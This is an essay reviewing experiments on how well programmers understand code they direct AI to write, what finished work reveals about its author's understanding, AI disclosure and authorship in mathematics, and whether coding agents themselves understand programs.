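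Of every 100 faults planted in self-written code, participants found 88.5. According to their answers, they remembered 52.5 of those and worked out the other 36, which is 76% of the 47.5 faults that memory did not catch. The same calculation gives 72% for machine-assisted code. In unseen code, where they had nothing to remember, they found 67%. With memory set aside, the difference between writing and directing shrinks from 8.5 percentage points to about 3. These figures are approximate, because people can't always tell whether they remembered something or worked it out, and the faults that memory missed may have been unusually hard or easy. Still, they suggest that much of what writing added here was memory of the wording, as the generation effect would predict.

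In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses, played on a 5-by-5 board, in which players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two AI systems, both based on GPT-4.1. One was a coding agent that edited the student's files. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the files, refused requests to do the task, and gave only short, generic examples, so the student still had to write the program.

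Balepur and colleagues did not include a group without AI because, they explain, people assigned to work without AI often use it anyway. Their study therefore compares using an agent to writing code with some AI help, and the result might have been different if the second group had worked alone.

The students worked for up to 50 minutes, then answered 12 multiple-choice questions about their own code. Nobody had told them the questions were coming, and while answering they could see only the snippets of code included in some questions.

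| Question | Agent | Restricted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What does this piece of your code do? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

The largest difference by far is in recognising one's own code. Agent users did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, while the others were almost always right. But this question measures little except memory for wording, because the two snippets do the same thing and someone who understood both perfectly might still not know which was hers.

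Questions about what a piece of code does are better evidence, because the students could read the code. A typical one showed the function that draws the board and asked for its main purpose. Agent users scored 23 points lower on these questions, and memory of the wording is unlikely to explain such a large difference. They also had more code to know about, probably because they had completed more of the task. The file containing most of the game's logic averaged 125 lines for them and 83 for the chatbot users. However, the amount of the task students completed predicted little about their comprehension scores.

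The groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, which is one of the four tests of understanding. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the page behaved without understanding its code. Chance could also have hidden a difference, because with three such questions per student, the result is compatible with a true difference of up to about 18 points in either direction.

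The students then had 20 minutes to extend their own programs, now all with the restricted chatbot. They had to add a win for occupying all four corners, colour the symbols and add a reset button. The groups did about equally well, although the agent users started with more complete programs. Balepur and colleagues think two effects cancelled out. In their statistical model, better starting code raised the agent users' scores by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and weaker comprehension lowered them by 0.20.

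This explanation is plausible but less secure than the comparison between the groups. The researchers assigned the AI systems at random, but they could not control how well students understood their programs. Students who understood more may also have been better programmers, and a short background quiz can only partly correct for this. The two groups were about equally able to add a reset button.

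### Learning a library while using it

People can also fail to learn things that apply beyond their own program. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well developers learned Trio, a library, or collection of ready-made code that other programs can use. Trio lets a Python program carry out several operations at overlapping times. The 52 participants had all used Python for more than a year, and none had used Trio.

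Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write complete, correct solutions. Both groups had the instructions and web search. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Afterwards they took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI. It covered concepts, reading code and finding errors, but not writing code, because the researchers did not want to penalise syntax errors.

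On average, the group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin give as 17%, although it is closer to 15%. A difference that large (0.74 standard deviations) would arise by chance in about 1% of such experiments. The group without AI scored higher at every level of programming experience. AI did not save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing their questions. It did help people finish, since everyone with AI completed the second task and four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

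Errors may explain part of the difference. The median participant without AI ran into three errors while programming, and the median participant with AI ran into one. Some were typing mistakes, which taught little. Others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as starting an operation and forgetting to wait for its result. A programmer can't keep fixing errors of that sort without learning how Trio works. The groups differed most on the quiz questions about finding errors and least on those about reading code, as one would expect if people learned from their errors. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, and they did not control how many errors people ran into. In interviews by Oertel and colleagues, five participants similarly said they had learned from their own mistakes where to look for the planted faults.

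Typing code seems to teach little by itself. Nine of the participants with AI pasted its code and nine retyped it. Retyping took longer, but the two groups' quiz scores did not differ notably. This fits Naur's view that building a theory is separate from typing a program, and it counts against the idea that copying out an agent's code is an easy way to learn it.

The quiz tested knowledge of Trio, so a person could have done well on it and forgotten how her own timer worked. Someone who already knew Trio could also have handed the timer to an agent without losing the knowledge the quiz tested. The result applies most to people who use AI for work they don't yet know how to do. It is still relevant to understanding a particular program, because a programmer who doesn't know how a library behaves will struggle to predict the effects of changing code that depends on it.

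### Studies that found little difference

Two smaller studies, in which people had to change a larger existing program, found no clear loss of comprehension. Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, asked 21 students to add user registration to a web shop with more than 200 files. Eleven could use ChatGPT and ten could not. The students then drew a diagram of the relevant parts of the system and answered questions about its details. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group with AI averaged 0.59 and the group without it 0.62.

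Next, to test transfer, all the students had to add a login feature, similar to the registration task, without AI or the web. Two of the ten who had worked without AI succeeded, as did one of the eleven who had used it. With so few successes, we can conclude almost nothing about which group had learned more.

The comprehension scores are not very informative either. Based on the averages and spreads that Alakmeh and colleagues report, the true effect of AI could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 0.25 to a gain of about 0.2. The loss in the Trio experiment, scaled to the spread of these scores, would be about 0.18, which is well within that range. So although the study found no major difference, it was too small to rule one out.

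Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add two features to a sports website of about 3,800 lines of code, one without AI and one with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. With Copilot, the students finished the first part of the work in half the time and passed more tests. On questions about the existing program, they scored 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ten of the 15 said Copilot had not helped them understand the program.

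All the students in this study worked without Copilot first. By the time they used it, they had spent half an hour with the program and answered one set of questions about it, so their scores should have risen. The scores did not rise. Copilot may have reduced learning by enough to offset the extra familiarity, but the students may instead have been tired, or had little more to learn in the time. Having half the students start with Copilot would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

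The loss may also be harder to see in existing programs because people have to explore such a program to change it, even with AI. Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT*, recorded ten advanced students working on a similar web application of 35,000 lines, five with ChatGPT and five without. They distinguished 25 kinds of problem-solving behaviour, such as forming a hypothesis or deciding on a step, and found all of them in both groups. The students with ChatGPT saved their files 134 times in total, compared with 290 for the others, and made larger changes between saves. They appear to have thought about the problem in ways similar to the other group while building the solution in bigger pieces.

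### How people use AI, and what they learn

Average scores don't show the large differences among people who use AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 participants who had AI into six patterns of use.

| What participants did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
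| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had the AI repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

Weighted by the number of people, these scores average 51%. The group without AI must then have averaged about two-thirds, so the people in the top three rows did about as well as that group or better. This doesn't establish that people can use AI freely and lose nothing as long as they ask for explanations.

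The table can't support that conclusion, because the study randomly assigned only who had AI, and participants chose how to use it. Someone who already has some grasp of overlapping operations may ask good conceptual questions, while someone who is lost may ask the AI to fix the same function five times. Their quiz scores would differ even if the way they used the AI had taught them nothing. The groups are also tiny. The one with the highest score had two people, so a bad day for either would have changed the score a good deal.

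In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people found faults more slowly when more of their final code came from the AI and when they had copied more of their prompts from the task description. Balepur and colleagues found that agent users who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while those who accepted them automatically averaged 62%. But the first group had also scored higher on the background quiz, taken before they used the agent. They still averaged less than the chatbot users, who scored about 84%, although this too compares a self-selected group with a randomly assigned one.

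The evidence on explanations conflicts. In the Trio experiment, the people who asked for explanations did well. Balepur and colleagues grouped the agent users building the game by their style of prompting. The six who asked the agent to explain the code had the lowest comprehension of any group, at 64%, while the nine who made requests in technical terms, naming the elements they wanted changed, had the highest, at 74%. The six may have asked because they were confused, or reading an explanation may teach less than producing one, as research on self-explanation would suggest, but neither experiment can settle which is true.

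Qiao and colleagues noticed that students with higher comprehension moved back and forth between writing code and inspecting it. While using Copilot, they went from writing to viewing about 11 times on average, compared with about twice for the other students. The other students spent three times as large a share of their time reading Copilot's replies. This pattern would fit either explanation: that checking code against one's own idea of it builds understanding, or that people who understand a program are better able to check it.

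Alakmeh and colleagues divided their participants into self-sufficient developers, developers who understood and planned the work but relied on AI to carry it out, and "AI-steered" developers, whom the AI led throughout. Average comprehension was 0.73, 0.76 and 0.36 respectively. The researchers formed the groups partly from these comprehension results, including the quality of people's diagrams, so the gap isn't strong evidence that heavy reliance on AI destroys understanding. Three of the eight AI-steered developers also had no access to AI during the study and were labelled by how the researchers thought they would work with it. Using AI in the experiment can't have caused their low scores.

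Understanding of AI-written code can improve over a longer project. *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a course in which student teams built software over several sessions. Students who wrote code without AI consistently understood it well, while the heaviest AI users understood very little of their code in the middle of the course. Towards the end, comprehension rose at all levels of AI use, and some teams improved while still using AI heavily. These students also chose how much AI to use, but their progress suggests that people can come to understand code they did not write if they keep working with it.

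### Small tasks and older models

The tasks in these experiments took minutes or, at most, a couple of hours, and participants answered the questions in the same session. None of the experiments tested whether participants could repair a program months later. Memory for wording fades, so the part of an author's advantage that depends on it may disappear by the time a program needs changing. Her understanding of why the program is structured as it is might last longer, in which case a delayed test would be a better measure of the theory Naur had in mind. Or everyone might forget nearly everything and have to reread the code. The five main studies can't distinguish between these outcomes.

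Participants' expectations also matter. Oertel and colleagues, like Balepur and colleagues, concealed the comprehension questions, and only 16% of the students who built the game had expected to extend it. If Grinschgl and colleagues' results on offloading carry over to programming, people who know they will have to maintain a program should lose less by using AI. The experiments are probably a better guide to people who want a task finished ("tests pass, zap, done," as one of Oertel and colleagues' interviewees put it) than to people who expect to be responsible for the result for years.

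The AI systems used also limit what these experiments show. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B are well behind the models of late 2026, and two of the three main experiments used chat assistants, which leave more work to the user than coding agents do. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because people would spend less time working out what to ask. Better models also make fewer errors for users to find and learn from, but they may write code that is easier to understand. Eight of Oertel and colleagues' interviewees, mostly less experienced programmers, blamed their weaker understanding on generated code that was more complicated than they expected or used functions they didn't know. Another interviewee said human-written code was easier to follow and cited the unseen function, but a machine had written that function too.

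Studies of newer ways of working with AI have so far not compared them with writing code by hand, which is the comparison needed to answer this question. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten experienced developers using Copilot as an agent on an unfamiliar web application, for up to two and a quarter hours each. The researchers graded the developers' explanations of their submitted code, but had no comparable group do the same work by hand.

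The amount of code probably matters most. A person who directs a machine to write a function of a few lines will almost certainly read all of it. Several participants in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues saw little difference between writing and directing at that size but expected one in larger programs. Someone who asks an agent for a whole application may read only a small part of the code. She will know what she asked for, but she will know most of the code little better than the participants who searched the unseen function knew that function. Those participants spent twice as long on each fault there as in code they had directed.

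## What a finished work shows about the person who presents it

Teachers, employers and journal editors usually see a finished work without seeing how it was made. When a student hands in a working program, her teacher has to judge from the program how likely she is to understand it. If people learn less about code when they direct a machine to write it, the teacher should be less confident than before, and a little arithmetic helps to work out by how much.

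### A working program as evidence

In an example with invented figures, a teacher sets a programming problem and thinks a certain student has a 0.5 probability of understanding it. Of the students who understand the problem, 90% present a working program. Of those who don't, 10% present one, by luck or by copying. Students who understand are therefore 9 times as likely to present a working program, and this number is called the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds by this ratio. If the student presents a working program, the odds that they understand the problem rise from 1:1 to 9:1, which is a probability of 0.90.

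Suppose every student now gets a coding agent, and 85% of those who don't understand the problem present a working program, compared with 90% of those who do. The ratio falls to about 1.06, so a working program raises the probability that a student understands the problem only from 0.5 to 0.51.

The teacher then asks the student to modify the program on the spot, without AI. Suppose 80% of the students who understand the program can do this, and 20% of the others can. Success is then 4 times as likely for a student who understands the program, so if this student succeeds, the probability that they understand it rises from 0.51 to about 0.81. Success on a second request of the same strength would raise it to 0.94, higher than the program alone could before AI.

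| What the teacher has seen | Probability of understanding, without AI | Probability of understanding, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| No working program | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Working program | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Working program, failed live request | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Working program, passed live request | 0.97 | 0.81 |

AI also makes a missing program less informative, because lack of understanding now stops so few students from producing one. The live request is imperfect evidence too, since with AI, about one in five of the students who present a program and then fail the request do understand the program.

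Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the observations are independent given understanding. This means that among students who understand the problem, those who presented a program are no more likely to pass the live request than those who didn't, and the same holds among students who don't understand it. This could easily be false, because students who present programs they don't understand may be the ones with the best agents and the fewest scruples, and they may also have an assistant hidden somewhere during the live request. If 75% of them pass with its help, the final probability is 0.53, and the teacher has learned little from the live request.

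### Skill that no longer shows in the work

In an experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students took a 12-question quiz on the languages used for web pages, then built a board game with either a coding agent or a restricted chatbot. Among the chatbot users, those with higher quiz scores built games that met more of the requirements. Among the agent users, quiz scores did not predict this, because nearly everyone's game was good. Someone grading the games could have learned something about the chatbot users' skill, but very little about the agent users' skill. Balepur and colleagues warn that agents can hide differences in skill this way in classrooms and hiring.

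Quiz scores still predicted how well students in both groups answered questions about their own code, so the questions revealed differences in skill that the agent users' games no longer showed. The quiz measured general skill, though, not understanding of this particular game. With 27 students in each group, the researchers could also have missed a weak relationship between the agent users' skill and their games.

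The later task of extending the games resembles the teacher's live request, but its result is less encouraging. Quiz scores predicted how well the chatbot users did, but not how well the agent users did. Several students said that good comments and well-named functions had made the extension easy. An agent's tidy code can therefore help people fulfil such a request, and a ratio of 4 may be too high when the change is as small as adding a reset button. A better request would resemble the one about the library's closure days, where the obvious edit passes the tests but may still be wrong.

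### Creating and recreating

When the physicist Richard Feynman died in 1988, his blackboard at the California Institute of Technology carried the sentence "What I cannot create, I do not understand." By that standard, being able to create something is necessary for understanding it but not sufficient, so a person could create something without understanding it.

Taken strictly, Feynman's sentence means that everyone who understands the problem can produce a program, which sets one of the teacher's two figures at 100%. It doesn't set the other figure, the share of people who produce a program without understanding the problem, which AI has raised. So even if Feynman is right, a finished program could be almost worthless as evidence of understanding.

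Richard Feynman wrote on his blackboard, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." By "create" he probably meant working things out for oneself, since the same blackboard carried the advice to know how to solve every problem that has been solved. In that sense, someone who asks an agent for a program has not created it. But Feynman's sentence is then too strict, since plenty of mathematicians understand proofs they could never have invented.

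In *Truly Part Of You*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) proposed a milder test. Could you regenerate an idea if it were deleted from your mind but you kept everything else you know? The test gets harder as more related knowledge is deleted with the idea. Yudkowsky thinks he could prove Pythagoras's theorem again if he lost every proof of it, but he is less sure that he would notice the theorem if he lost all knowledge of it.

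He explains why this matters with the example of a shepherd who drops a pebble into a bucket for each sheep that leaves the fold and takes one out for each that returns. An apprentice can copy the routine perfectly, but if he thinks it works by magic, he won't know what to do after dropping in an extra pebble by accident. Being able to regenerate an idea helps with repairing things, and Naur wanted a programmer's theory to help in the same way.

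A teacher could apply the test by taking away a student's code and asking her to rebuild it without AI. If she has forgotten that the first n odd numbers add up to n², she will recover the formula in a minute if she remembers how the Ls fit around a square, but may not if she only ever saw an agent's "multiply n by n". A student with a good memory can also pass without understanding the formula. In a comment on *Truly Part Of You*, a reader describes deriving the quadratic formula from scratch for a daughter and being unable to tell how much faint memories had guided the work.

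Another commenter objects that nobody can derive the foreign word for "desk" from anything else they know. Programs contain many facts like this. The library's programmer couldn't regenerate the 14-day loan period or the 20-pence fine, and forgetting them wouldn't count against her, but she ought to be able to regenerate why fines and insurance count days differently. So the test is fair for the reasons behind a program but not for its arbitrary settings.

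### Students who could not explain their own programs

A working program was never conclusive evidence that its author understood it, even when the author had typed every line. Two Finnish studies collected their data in 2020 and 2021, before AI coding assistants were in common use.

In *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021) questioned adults on an open online course about programs they had just submitted. In one exercise, the students wrote a function that takes a musical note and a pitch, such as G and 4, and returns "G4". Of the 72 students whose function passed all the tests, 27 (38%) gave a wrong or irrelevant answer to at least one of three questions about it. In another exercise, they printed countdowns for three rockets with one loop inside another, and 20 of the 66 who passed the tests (30%) gave at least one such answer. Some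 of them thought the inner loop printed "Lift off!", although that line comes after the countdown finishes.

Not all these students lacked understanding. They answered in their own words, many of them in a second language, and some seem to have confused technical terms. The later study, *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge* (Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen, 2023), avoided this problem with multiple-choice questions, which software generated from each student's program. The 291 participants were engineering students on their second programming course, who had to write a program that averaged a list of rainfall figures and ignored invalid entries. Each student got two or three questions, which asked which words in the program were variable names, from which line the program could jump to its error-handling code, and what a particular line was for. Of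 the 291 students, 79 (27%) got at least one question wrong.

Lehtinen and colleagues point out that some of the mistakes could come from carelessness and others from copied code. Still, the answers showed differences between students that their working programs did not. Students who got the question about error handling wrong finished the course with a median of 4,228 points, compared with 5,366 for those who got it right. The gap was larger for the question about a line's purpose, although only ten students got that one wrong. Failing to pick out the variable names did not predict course points, perhaps because students can follow what a program does without knowing the vocabulary.

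If the questions in these studies had been perfect tests, between 62% and 73% of the students with working programs would have understood their code. The true share could be lower because the questions were easy, or higher because people make slips. Either way, the teacher's 0.90 looks too high for beginners. A working program was only moderately good evidence of understanding even before AI weakened it, at least for people still learning to program. The studies don't show how often experienced programmers fail to understand their own code.

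### What a machine-made work can still show

Even if a machine wrote every line, somebody decided what to ask for. A decision is evidence of understanding if people without understanding would seldom have made it. For example, anyone can tell an agent working on a library's software to stop counting closure days, but few people who don't know how the library works would tell it to leave closure days out of the fines, keep them in the insurer's report, and use the calendar of the branch that lent the book. A specification this precise is good evidence that the person who wrote it understands the problem. But agents can write specifications too, so it is better evidence if the person wrote it before the agent had explained anything, or if it contains facts that weren't in the files.

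The choice of problem can also show a person's judgment. In *Legibility of Effort*, Royalty (2026) describes GardenCam, a website that let people watch basketball fans celebrating outside Madison Square Garden through New York's traffic cameras. He suspects many people could have built it with AI, but his friend Morry Kolman did, having already made a popular website for taking selfies with the same cameras. This is evidence that Kolman is good at choosing projects. An employer couldn't tell from the choice alone whether the maker of such a site understood its code, since a person can pick an excellent problem without knowing how the solution works.

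Royalty writes about effort, and he admits that he judges it by crude signs. When a website has the cream background and single coloured word that he associates with the AI model Claude, he assumes that its author put little thought into the design, and often into the rest of the site too. He says this is unfair. The method will also probably stop working as soon as the models' habits change, or when someone asks for a different background.

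Rejecting bad output can be stronger evidence of understanding than a finished program or proof. Suppose an agent writes a patch for a library's report of overdue books. All the tests pass, but the programmer rejects the patch because the rule it adds to the report will also be needed to calculate fines. Someone who didn't understand the program would have had no reason to reject it. The finished program doesn't contain the patch, so nobody can give her credit for rejecting it unless she keeps a record of her instructions and the versions she turned down. The record has to include her reasons, because people who don't understand the code also reject patches.

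### Asking the person

An oral examination replaces much of the lost evidence. The examiner can choose questions after seeing the work, follow up a vague answer, and ask for predictions and changes as well as explanations. Even a student who has memorised the summary an agent wrote for her can't memorise answers to every possible change. However, oral examinations take a lot of examiners' time, and their results also depend on nerves and fluency. The students on the online course who answered in a second language might have done no better in speech.

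Generating the questions automatically takes less work. Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva (2021), in *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically*, proposed having software write questions about each learner's own code, and Balepur and colleagues used a language model to do this for the board games. The choice of question makes a large difference. Lehtinen and colleagues describe an earlier trial with Java programs, in which students correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about a program's text but fewer than half of those about what happens when it runs, though they were fairly confident about both. Either kind of question only works if students are supervised, because an AI system can answer it as easily as it wrote the program.

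Nobody can examine everyone who submits something over the internet. In January 2026 the makers of tldraw, a drawing program whose code is public, began automatically closing changes proposed by outsiders because so many came entirely from AI tools. Royalty's explanation is that reviewing contributions was worth the effort when bad ones were easy to spot. The policy also shuts out people who understand the code, and they have lost an easy way to show that they do.

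### Disclosure in mathematics

In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) argue that written mathematics has generally served as evidence that its author understood it. They imagine two identical papers, one written without AI and the other generated entirely by it. Only the first gives readers the traditional reason to presume that its author engaged with the ideas. That presumption could already be wrong because, as they note, a person can produce a correct paper by mechanical manipulation with little thought for what it means. They add that someone else may study an AI-generated result deeply and explain it well.

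Disclosing how AI was used helps readers decide how much weight to give the work as evidence of understanding, though the disclosure is not itself such evidence. In the teacher's example, a reliable statement that a student worked without AI would restore the ratio of 9, and a statement that an agent wrote everything would leave it near 1.

Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints (papers posted online before peer review) that acknowledged AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. That month, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

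In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, the mathematician Hendrik De Bie (2026) examined 152 preprints posted in two fields during one week in September. Of these, 53 (35%) reported using AI for the mathematics, 8 reported using it only for things like language or figures, 6 stated that their authors had used no AI, and 85 (56%) had no statement. De Bie thinks actual use is higher than reported, so a reader can't conclude much from a missing statement. An omission would be more informative if authors had to include a statement, and De Bie reports that the publisher Springer plans to require one with all new submissions by the end of 2026.

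Many disclosures of AI use are also too vague to be useful. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* describes how one of its authors was asked for an opinion on a paper that he suspected AI had written from beginning to end. The paper's author had disclosed preparing it with the help of AI, which could describe almost any use of AI. De Bie recommends naming the models, listing the theorems or sections they contributed to, and stating whether they were used to explore, prove or check. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require this sort of detail. He begins by disclosing that he used a model to find examples, look for legal precedents, remind him of words and help with the bibliography, but wrote the text himself. Readers still have to take an author's word for all of this, and an author who wants credit for an AI's proof has a reason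 to be vague.

### Who signs, and who can answer

Rules of authorship deal mainly with credit and responsibility. The International Mathematical Union endorses the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), and more than 4,400 people have signed it. The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose their tools, reserves credit for humans, and makes human authors solely responsible for the correctness of their arguments, whatever tools they used. But not everyone reserves credit for humans. According to Hadari and Koberda, Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

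Some mathematicians declined to sign the declaration because they think an AI system that finds a valid proof may deserve authorship. In reply, Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* treats human authorship as a political position that can't be deduced from the concept of an author. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, does argue from that concept that AI agents can't be authors, because nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute.

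The old conventions are also awkward in practice. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) discusses a result that an internal OpenAI model produced and that the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin soon improved in his own paper. Mathematicians often merge papers in such cases, but the only byline the blog suggests for a merged paper is Sawin and OpenAI. A reader could not learn from the company's name who understood the original proof.

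Readers learn more from a human name on a proof, but not necessarily that the person understands it. Someone can take responsibility for a proof because a proof assistant has checked it, or because she trusts the model, and still be unable to say why the theorem is true. Two of the proposed rules come closer to requiring understanding. The Leiden Declaration suggests that mathematical organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments that automated tools produce. Pennock wants scientists who use AI agents to answer questions about the work from other researchers and the public. A description is the weaker requirement because an AI system can draft one for an author to sign. It is much harder for an author to rely on an AI system when answering questions at a seminar, with no time to consult it.

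## Whether the machine that wrote it understands it

A coding agent can answer questions about its work for as long as anyone asks them. If a student answered equally well, her teacher would conclude that she understood her program. Whether the same conclusion holds for the agent depends on what understanding is and how easily a machine can give good answers without it.

A finished program or proof is weak evidence of understanding on its own, because a machine can make many attempts and keep only what works. Suppose, for illustration, that a system with no understanding of a task has a 5% chance on each attempt of writing a program that passes the tests. In 100 independent attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of producing at least one that passes. A system that understood the task could hardly do better, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Formal proofs are similar, since a proof assistant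 rejects faulty steps and a system can keep proposing new ones. But blind guessing would never find a long program or proof, because there are too many possibilities. A system that finds one must be good at choosing what to try, though people disagree about whether that skill amounts to understanding.

### The Chinese room

Naur thought that only human beings could have the theory of a program, and some programmers now cite his essay to argue that language models lack one. Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building"*, argues that models train on what programmers have written, and that the text people produce when they build a theory is not the theory. He borrows Ryle's image of a farmer who digs and gravels a path and can then stroll along it. Building a theory is like digging the path, and explaining the theory is like strolling along it. Dave concludes that a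 model that has only taken in other people's explanations has not built a theory, so it can at most appear to have one.

Readers can build a theory from a text, even though he is right that the text isn't the theory, and Ryle thought that intelligent pupils could learn one from lessons. Agents also no longer learn only from finished texts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model of that name partly to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, and coding agents run their programs and correct the failures. Ryle is also an awkward source for his argument, because Ryle is best known for attacking the "ghost in the machine", the idea that a hidden mental process must lie behind intelligent behaviour. If an agent could do a thing intelligently, explain it, answer questions about it and argue for it, Ryle would have had trouble calling its theory a mere appearance.

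The American philosopher John Searle offered a stronger argument in 1980. He imagined sitting in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the symbols by their shapes, copies out the ones the book prescribes and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside think a native speaker wrote the answers, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer running a program also handles symbols only by their shape, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. He didn't deny that machines could think, since he regarded the brain as one. If the people outside asked for changes to a library's lending program, he could return correct code without knowing that it had anything to do with books.

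According to the systems reply, the man in Searle's room does the job of a computer's processor, which nobody expects to understand anything. On this view, if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rule book and paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not know what any of the symbols meant. Some defenders of the reply think the man is a poor judge of whether the system understands. If someone asks him in English when the library opens, he has no idea, but if someone asks in Chinese, he writes down the correct hours. They conclude that the memorised system may understand things that the man does not, which Searle found absurd.

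No test can settle the dispute, because both sides agree on everything the Chinese room does. They disagree about whether understanding requires anything beyond abilities, such as an awareness of what the symbols mean. If understanding is a set of abilities, as Hills holds, a room that could pass every possible test would understand Chinese. Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, takes this view for practical purposes. He has some sympathy for the claim that only minds can have theories, but when he sees a model test hypotheses and answer correctly, he doesn't much care whether it has a real theory or "some synthetic equivalent".

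That is a reasonable attitude for someone who needs a program repaired. But Searle's room performs perfectly only because he said it does. Actual agents make mistakes, so one still has to find out which abilities they have. Naur's criteria are a good place to start. He held that a person who has the theory of a program can relate it to the world, justify its parts and adapt it to new demands.

### Relating a program to the world

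Searle also considered a robot with cameras and limbs, and argued that its sensors would only supply more symbols. On the ability view, contact with the world matters because it lets an agent check what it would otherwise have to guess.

Coding agents do a lot of checking. Monperrus analysed 29,260 of his own sessions with coding agents between February and October 2026. About a quarter of the lines of code the agents wrote were in programs he calls probes, which they ran once to find something out and never saved. In one session, an agent wrote a short program to create a Telegram channel, looked at the response, and then wrote code to extract the new channel's identifier from responses in that format. Of about 25,000 saved edits, at least 11.6% contained a name or number that had first appeared in the output of something the agent ran. When Monperrus paired edits with the output of unrelated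 sessions, the figure was 0.12%, so coincidence explains very little of the overlap. He also cites a study at Anthropic in which a coding agent learned to control a four-legged robot 19 times faster than the faster of two human teams.

All the sessions came from one researcher, who tells his agents to check their results. A copied number shows only that the agent looked, not that it saw why the number mattered. No run of the library's program could reveal whether the insurer counts the days when the library is closed. An agent may well know from its training that libraries seldom charge fines for days when they are closed, but it doesn't know this particular library. Neither would a newly hired programmer, but she would ask the librarians. An agent can also ask, but only if it notices that there is something to ask about. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) says that models still find it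 difficult to infer what users intend and to respect constraints they haven't stated. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has little reason to exaggerate this weakness in general, although it may gain from a test on which its rivals do badly.

### Justifying its parts

Gupta and Pruthi use an example from physics to show that a person can know how something works and still be unable to justify it. Niels Bohr proposed that electrons in an atom keep to certain orbits and jump between them. Someone could picture the jumps, or even simulate them correctly, without knowing that Bohr introduced them to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies. Popper held that such a person does not understand the theory as a solution to a problem.

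Researchers trained a language model on the board game Othello and found that they could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, so it was apparently keeping track of the board. Gupta and Pruthi argue that keeping track of states is not enough for understanding, though they don't deny that AI systems can understand things.

An agent that reads the library's program can offer a plausible reason why the program stores loan dates and not due dates, for instance that it doesn't need to store dates it can calculate. The actual reason is that the loan period sometimes changes, but if nobody wrote that down, both an agent and a human newcomer can only guess.

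Agents are more likely to understand code they have just written or investigated. Goedecke points out that their logs contain many hypotheses about how a system works, followed by attempts to confirm or refute them. He usually races one or more agents to find the cause of a fault, and sometimes they find it first. He refuses to believe that anything could debug a million lines of code without building a theory of how it works, though he expects agents to do worse on unusual programs than on common kinds. This is one programmer's experience, but finding a real fault is much harder to fake than an explanation.

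### Good explanations and bad examples

Two experiments on older models suggest that it is risky to assume a machine can use what it explains well, though we usually assume this of people.

West and colleagues (2023) observed in *The Generative AI Paradox* that people generally find it easier to judge good work than to produce it. They proposed that AI models are different, and that a model that writes as well as a person will understand what it writes less well than that person does. They measured understanding by having models choose the right answer from several candidates or answer questions about text the models had written.

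On 10 of 13 sets of language tasks, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did better than people at writing answers but worse at picking out the correct one, and both models did so on 7 of the 13. GPT-4 always chose the right summary of an article when the alternatives were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People's accuracy stayed high. In another example, GPT-4 wrote a story about friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, but when asked about the story, it answered that they had sketched only one.

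The comparison with people is weaker for questions about a model's own writing, because West and colleagues assumed, without testing, that people would answer such questions almost perfectly. That assumption is doubtful for programs, as Lehtinen and colleagues found when they questioned students about their own working code.

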